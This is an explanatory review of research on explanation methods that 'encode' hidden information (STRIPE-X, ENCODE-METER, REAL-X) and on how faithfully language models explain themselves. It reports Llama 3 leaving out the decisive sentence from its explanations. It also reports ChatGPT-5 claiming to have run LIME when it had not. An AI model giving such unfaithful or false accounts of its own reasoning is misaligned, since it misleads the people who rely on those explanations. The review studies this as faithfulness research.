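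This gap in the theorem matters less in practice than it may seem, because a method that hides the switch on 1% of inputs is nearly as informative as one that never does, and few users would prefer a method that always marks hair colour. The gap does affect how to read a score. If the probabilities are exact, a STRIPE-X score below −H(y) proves that a method encodes, but a score above −H(y) doesn't show whether it does. Users who only want to know whether a method encodes can look at ENCODE-METER directly.

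### Estimating the score

With real data, both parts of STRIPE-X have to come from trained models. Puli and colleagues estimate them as follows:

1. They train a masked-input predictor to estimate q(y | x_v), which gives the EVAL-X score. It needs to handle only the selections that the explanation method produces, which training assigns to inputs at random.
2. They train a classifier to guess which selection the method made for an input, given the values of the features in some set v. In one version of each training example the classifier also receives the label, and in the other it receives a "null" value instead.
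3. For each explanation in the test data, they draw labels from the masked-input predictor. They then compare the classifier's probability that the method chose v when it knows the drawn label with its probability when it doesn't. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is the estimate of ENCODE-METER.

In the switch example, a perfect classifier given a = 1 outputs a probability of 0.5 that the rule marked a. If it is also given the label, the probability is 0.64 for y = 1 and 0.17 for y = 0. The divergences from 0.5 are 0.041 and 0.243. Weighted by the predictor's label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, they average 0.102, as before.

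The third step has to use the predictor's labels instead of the observed ones. The observed labels come only from inputs where the rule marked a, and 90% of those have y = 1. Using the resulting weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.062, which is about 40% too low.

The classifier has to be trained again for every explanation method, which takes a lot of compute when there are many to compare. To avoid this retraining, Puli and colleagues describe an alternative, though they used the classifier in their experiments. The alternative trains one generative model to fill in the rest of an input, given some of its values and a label. For the explanation "a = 1", they would draw many labels from the masked-input predictor, generate a complete input for each, and run the explanation method on all of them. The estimate is the mutual information between the labels and whether the method again marks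 only a. This requires a good generative model and many runs of the explanation method, which would be slow for something like SHAP.

### Tests on simulated data and composite images

Puli and colleagues first tested STRIPE-X on two simulated datasets with five features. One is the switch example with two extra noise bits. In the other, the switch is a bit and the remaining four features are continuous. The label is 1 with probability σ(5x_1) or σ(5x_2), depending on the switch, where σ is the logistic function.

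They compared a position code, a prediction-based rule and a rule that hides the switch with a non-encoding rule that always marks x_1.

EVAL-X scored the rule that hides the switch at about −0.4 and the non-encoding rule at about −0.6. STRIPE-X reversed this order. In both datasets, it scored all three encoding rules below −0.69 and the non-encoding rule above −0.69.

The second test used the composite images described earlier, in which a colour decides which of two animal photographs determines the label. Puli and colleagues trained their networks on 8,000 images and computed EVAL-X and STRIPE-X on another 10,000. The last column of the table follows from the two before it, since the penalty is 20 times ENCODE-METER:

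| Marked part of the image | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X | Implied ENCODE-METER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the photograph that determines the label | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 | 0.002 |
| Always the bottom photograph | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 | 0 |
| Only the photograph that determines the label | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 | 0.023 |
| The patch that best supports the prediction from the full image | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 | 0.045 |
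| Upper or lower colour patch, depending on the label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 | 0.263 |

Higher is better for all three scores. Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explanations above all three encoding ones.

The ranking is correct, but the estimates behind it are much too low. If a network could always tell cats from dogs, ENCODE-METER would be 0.216 for the rule that marks only the photograph that determines the label. The estimate is about a tenth of that. For the position code, the exact value is 0.693 and the estimate is 0.263.

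The likely reason is that the classifier's task is hard. The label is related to the colour only through the animal in the photograph, so to use the label the classifier has to recognise the animal and check whether the label matches it. A classifier that can't do this will ignore the label, and the estimated penalty will be zero. Undertrained networks therefore tend to make encoding explanations look better than they are.

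These errors also affect the choice of α. With exact probabilities, an α of 1.9 would push the rule that hides the colour below the floor, but with the estimates in the table, it takes about 12. The best explanation also received a small penalty, although it doesn't encode, and an α above roughly 175 would push it below the floor too. The value of 20 lies between these limits, but on another dataset the range could be narrower or not exist.

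Puli and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They report that α = 20 separated known encoding explanations from known non-encoding ones, so the clean separation in the table is not an independent test of that value. Someone with new data could calibrate α similarly, by building a position code and a constant rule and checking that the score separates them. That check would not show that the score can detect subtler encoding.

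### REAL-X with a size limit

Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X to score REAL-X, which was not designed to encode. When limited to one feature or one patch, REAL-X mostly makes the same choice as the rule that hides the control-flow feature. STRIPE-X detected this encoding, with scores below −0.69 in both the simulations and the images.

This result comes from the REAL-X objective itself, which favours an encoding explanation under a size limit. Puli and colleagues didn't train a selector network in the simulation with discrete features, so poor training can't explain it. For every possible input, they picked the feature with the highest average log-likelihood, which is what a perfectly trained selector would do. Some mismatches with the rule are expected, because x_1 and x_2 predict the label equally well when they are equal.

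This result is compatible with the findings of Ellinson and colleagues, who list REAL-X among the methods that avoid information leakage. REAL-X identified the switch feature every time in their tests, but those tests did not fix the number of features REAL-X marked, so it could include the switch along with the features that the switch made relevant. Together, the findings suggest that encoding is a particular risk for users who want very short explanations from REAL-X.

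### Methods with many possible selections

The tests above involve only a few possible selections. But when an explanation marks the top 5% of the pixels in a photograph, almost every image gets its own selection. The classifier then has about as many categories as images, with very few examples of each.

More data wouldn't fully solve this, because ENCODE-METER itself shrinks when a method spreads its choices over many selections. The indicator E_v records only whether the method chose exactly the set v. If the method rarely chooses v among inputs with the same values, knowing whether it did usually reveals very little.

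Suppose a method marks the copied bit in the switch example together with one of ten irrelevant features, and another irrelevant feature, which is hidden, determines which of the ten. A user who knows the method and sees a = 1 can still infer that the label is 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7, so the explanation is just as misleading as before. But among inputs with a = 1, the method now makes each selection that includes a only 5% of the time, and ENCODE-METER falls from 0.102 to 0.006. The STRIPE-X score with α = 20 rises from −2.48 to −0.56, which is better than the score for always marking a.

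A simpler comparison avoids this problem by measuring how well the label can be predicted from whole explanations, including the selection, and subtracting how well it can be predicted from the values alone. The difference is 0.12 in this example, with or without the ten irrelevant features. Jethani and colleagues similarly compared the accuracy of each method's own predictor with that of a separate one. The simpler comparison needs a predictor trained on the method's explanations, and that predictor could also be hard to train when there are many selections.

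### Other detectors, and training against the score

The experimental evidence for STRIPE-X still comes from the paper that introduced it, and related work has used other tests. Oosterhuis and colleagues look for methods that predict better than is possible without leakage. They calculate the limit with linear programming, a standard optimisation technique that uses no trained networks, so estimation error can't distort it. But the calculation requires the exact probability of every input and label, and a separate variable for every combination of marked values, which means 59,049 variables for just ten bits. A method can also leak without beating the limit, so passing this test, like scoring above the floor on STRIPE-X, doesn't clear a method.

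*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses an attack to detect codes in jointly trained text explainers. Suppose the selector marks a full stop in positive reviews, and the predictor learns to treat a full stop as a positive sign. A third network, the attacker, learns to mark parts of a review that make the predictor answer wrongly. It can mark the full stop in a negative review, and the predictor will call the review positive. To discourage such codes, Liu and colleagues also train the predictor to answer 50/50 on whatever the attacker marks. On beer reviews, the attacker succeeded very often against ordinary training but only about half the time against the modified training.

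One of Liu and colleagues' supporting experiments is less convincing. They trained a selector to mark about 10% of each review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. They take this as evidence that a selector can create a false correlation. However, the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorised many of the training examples.

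The repair seems to improve explanations. With about 10% of the text marked, agreement with human annotators (measured by F1 score) rose from 48.8 to 57.8 for reviews of a beer's appearance and from 33.5 to 47.1 for reviews of hotel service. Each text result comes from a single random seed. On two graph datasets, where Liu and colleagues averaged five runs, the gains were 3.6 and 1.4 points, which is similar to or smaller than the variation between runs.

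Agreement with annotators doesn't test for encoding, and the attack may not detect a hidden control-flow feature. Liu and colleagues' theory covers patterns that are independent of the label in the original data, such as punctuation. In the switch example, however, the marked bit is related to the label. If the label always equals the copied bit and the attacker may mark only a or b, the attacker can mislead the predictor only when the two bits differ. They differ half of the time, and Liu and colleagues interpret a success rate of one half as a sign that the predictor has not learned a code.

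Puli and colleagues suggest training an explainer to maximise STRIPE-X with REINFORCE-style gradients, a method that tries different selections and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They did not test this. The classifier in ENCODE-METER would have to be updated whenever the explainer changed, because it models the explainer's current behaviour. The explainer could also learn to exploit the classifier's errors, or reduce its penalty by varying which irrelevant features it selects, as in the example with ten such features.

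## Encoding in the words a language model picks to explain itself

When a language model is asked why it gave a certain answer, its reply is called a self-explanation. If the reply consists of words picked from the input, it can encode, like any other selection. Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X to look for encoding in the words picked by Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024.

### Reviews with a switch in the second sentence

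They generated 10,000 short film reviews from a template. Each review began "My day was … and the movie was …", with an adjective in each gap. The second sentence was either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". This sentence acts as a control-flow feature because it determines which of the two adjectives describes the film.

The prompt contained two worked examples showing how the second sentence determines the right adjective. Puli and colleagues then asked Llama to think step by step, state the sentiment, and explain it with as few words from the review as possible. To discourage encoding, they also told it to include all the words it had looked at, since an explanation can't encode if it contains every word that influenced the selection.

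One of the reviews was "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." Llama picked only the word "hollow". When the second sentence was "oh wait, reverse the adjectives" instead, Llama picked only "resplendent". The second sentence determined which word Llama picked, but neither explanation included it. In more than 70% of cases, Llama picked the right adjective and left out the second sentence.

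A simplified calculation shows how much this omission can hide. Suppose each adjective is equally likely to be positive or negative, and both endings are equally common. Someone who knows only that the second adjective is "hollow" should put the probability of a negative review at 75%. In half of the reviews "hollow" describes the film, and in the other half the first adjective does, which is negative half of the time. But someone who also knows that Llama picks the adjective that describes the film can be certain that the review is negative.

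To measure the encoding, Puli and colleagues kept the 8,136 reviews with the five most common selections. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older language model, both to predict the sentiment from the selected words and to guess which selection Llama had made. On 1,017 test reviews, the results were:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| EVAL-X | −0.497 |
| ENCODE-METER | 0.114 |
| STRIPE-X with α = 20 | −2.78 |
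| Lowest possible score without encoding | −0.69 |

The conclusion doesn't depend on the large penalty, because with these estimates any α above about 1.7 would push the score below −0.69. Errors in the fine-tuned models are a bigger concern, since Puli and colleagues did not report a score for a known non-encoding explanation of the same reviews. But the pattern also appears in the selections themselves, so the result is unlikely to be only an estimation error.

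### What the result depends on

The instructions about length and completeness conflict. The shortest plausible explanation is a single adjective, but a complete one also needs the second sentence. Puli and colleagues conclude that Llama encoded despite being told to include every word it had looked at, but Llama may have left out the second sentence because they also asked for as few words as possible. Rerunning the experiment without the request for brevity would help separate these possibilities.

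The experiment also covers only one model and one template. Much more capable models have appeared since 2024, and they may follow the instruction about completeness better. The template makes the second sentence decisive in every review, which helps detect encoding, but most real reviews are not structured this way. Words such as "not" or "supposedly" can be similarly decisive in ordinary text, but the experiment does not measure how often a model would leave them out.

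STRIPE-X compares the selected words with the sentiment label. It doesn't examine the computation inside Llama, so a bad score doesn't show which words the model relied on for its answer. In the pair of reviews above, the adjectives stayed the same but the selected word changed, which shows that the second sentence affected the explanation.

A person who sees the highlighted word in the full review can still read the second sentence, so they would probably judge the sentiment correctly, but they might conclude that only the adjective mattered. The omission is more serious when someone passes on the explanation without the review or uses it to train a model. Puli and colleagues point out that developers use explanations from large models to improve smaller ones, which could learn from them to ignore informative parts of the input.

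The measurement would be hard to repeat on ordinary reviews, because ENCODE-METER works poorly when almost every text has its own selection. A simpler check is to change an unmarked part of the text and see whether the model marks different words. This check corresponds to the strict rule of Oosterhuis and colleagues, so it would also flag influences unrelated to the label.

### Later tests of highlighted words

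More recent studies of self-explanations instead mostly test whether the model's answer changes when someone hides the words it named. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) is the closest to the Llama 3 experiment. It compares the words that models highlight with those that people highlight. The current version covers four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral). The models classified film reviews, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles and checked claims about climate change.

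Brandl and Eberle measured agreement with human highlights using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film reviews, between 0.12 and 0.48 for the news articles, and between 0.12 and 0.24 for the climate claims. The low scores on climate claims are partly due to the difficulty of the task, since the human annotators had a kappa of only 0.36 with each other.

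In the film reviews and news articles, masking the words that the models had highlighted reduced the models' confidence in the correct answer at least as much as masking the words that people had highlighted. The drop was steepest when Brandl and Eberle ordered the words by trial, masking first whichever word had the largest effect. The effect was weaker when the model's words were in random order. The models' words also did better than gradient-based attributions, which often gave high scores to formatting markers. This comparison is less even because the attributions' own scores determined their ranking.

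Like the earlier scores based on removing features, a masking test would miss the encoding in the Llama 3 experiment. Masking "hollow" in the review above should sharply reduce the model's confidence, so the explanation would pass even though it leaves out the second sentence.

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. They asked Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 to score each field or word by how much it contributed to the decision. They then removed a growing share of the highest-scoring items and measured how well the model still matched records. Lower results are better on their measure, because performance should fall quickly when the most important items are removed. Self-explanations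 got between 0.13 and 0.32, while methods that compute scores by changing the records and observing the output stayed below 0.1. Those methods have an advantage partly because the test also changes the records.

The scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. For Claude and Llama, the rank correlation between scores from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, while for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. None of the three models had run a formal attribution method. When Teofili and colleagues asked how they had calculated the scores, ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, although in some replies it said the numbers were placeholders. Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run the full algorithm.

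Training can improve performance on tests of this kind. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked two versions of Tulu 2, an older model, to name the most important word in a text, then replaced that word with a redaction marker. Across three tasks, this changed the model's answer in 12% to 25% of cases. After they trained each model to name the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, the answer changed in 20% to 46% of cases, although the smaller model got worse on one task.

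The figures can be low even when a model names the most influential word. On a sentiment task, redacting that word changed the smaller model's answer in only 34% of cases. Training of this kind could also teach encoding. In the switch example, hiding the copied bit reduces confidence at least as much as hiding any other single bit, so the training target would often include the copied bit and leave out the switch.

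None of these three studies measures whether the choice of words reveals more about the label than the words themselves do. The Llama 3 experiment appears to be the only published measurement of encoding, as Puli and colleagues define it, in words a language model picked to explain itself. Good results on masking tests don't replace such a measurement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that highlighted words can do well on faithfulness tests without being good indicators of how a model uses its context.

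### Why free-text reasons need a different definition

Language models can also explain their answers in their own words, which can be more useful than highlighting. Puli and colleagues give the example of a question about who won a ski halfpipe event three years after her debut in 2021. Highlighting "3 years after her debut in 2021" doesn't show how the model reached the answer, while a written explanation can include the fact that the year in question is 2024.

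The definition of encoding doesn't apply to a model's written explanations. A written explanation isn't a subset of the input, so it can't be split into a selection and its values. It can also state the label directly, as in "The review is negative because 'hollow' describes the film." That sentence doesn't explain why "hollow" describes the film and "resplendent" doesn't.

A ban on stating the answer would exclude most good explanations. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time in a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time in a set that asked how two sentences relate logically. They therefore tried to measure what an explanation contributes beyond the answer.

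Their method trains a second model, the simulator, to predict the first model's output. The simulator makes three predictions for each example: one from the input and the explanation, one from the input alone, and one from the explanation alone. If the third prediction is correct, the explanation counts as leaking. The gain from an explanation is 1 if the simulator is right only when it has the explanation, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The score is then

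LAS = ½ × (average gain of leaking explanations + average gain of non-leaking explanations)

Each group gets half of the weight, whatever its size, so that the more common leaking explanations don't dominate the result. The table shows the scores in percentage points for human explanations and four ways of training a model to write them:

| Source of the explanation | Sentence pairs: simulator accuracy | Sentence pairs: LAS | Common-sense questions: simulator accuracy | Common-sense questions: LAS |
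|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Model writes a reason for every possible answer, then chooses | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| Model answers, then explains its answer | 100.0% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Model writes a reason, then answers | 93.9% | 0.6 | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Model answers and explains separately | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |

On the common-sense questions, explanations from the model that explained its own answer led to the highest simulator accuracy, but their LAS was slightly negative. Accuracy alone would have made them look better than the human explanations. Crowdworkers' ratings had a similar weakness, because the strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

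With this adjustment, a few unusual cases can change the score. If 970 of 1,000 explanations leak, each of the other 30 counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. The division into leaking and non-leaking explanations is also unreliable. Hase and colleagues acted as the simulator themselves for 600 examples, and they could guess the output from 87 of the 214 explanations that their model had classed as non-leaking.

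*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) questions whether averaging the two groups solves the problem, especially when trivial explanations leak the label. An explanation that only repeats the answer still gets a positive gain whenever the simulator would otherwise have been wrong. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) adds that leakage may be common enough to overwhelm the effect of averaging.

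LAS would also have trouble detecting the omission in the Llama 3 experiment. A good simulator that reads the full review can work out the sentiment without the explanation, so the gain is zero whether or not the explanation mentions the second sentence.

Later researchers have tried other approaches. *Evaluating Explanations* trains a student model with explanations, then tests it on new inputs without them, so a leaked answer can't help during the test. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes REV, which measures how much new information about the label an explanation adds to the input. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) discusses a score that is higher when explanations mention influential words more often than less influential ones.

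*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that seems better suited to hidden switches. An observer sees a model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and predicts its answer to a similar question. A faithful explanation should make these predictions more accurate. In the review above, an observer told only that "hollow" made the review negative might expect the same answer after the ending changes to "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". An explanation that mentioned the second sentence's role would help the observer predict the change to positive. Stating the original answer would not be enough, because the observer has to predict a different one. But the test can reveal an omission only if the similar questions change the part of the input the explanation left out.
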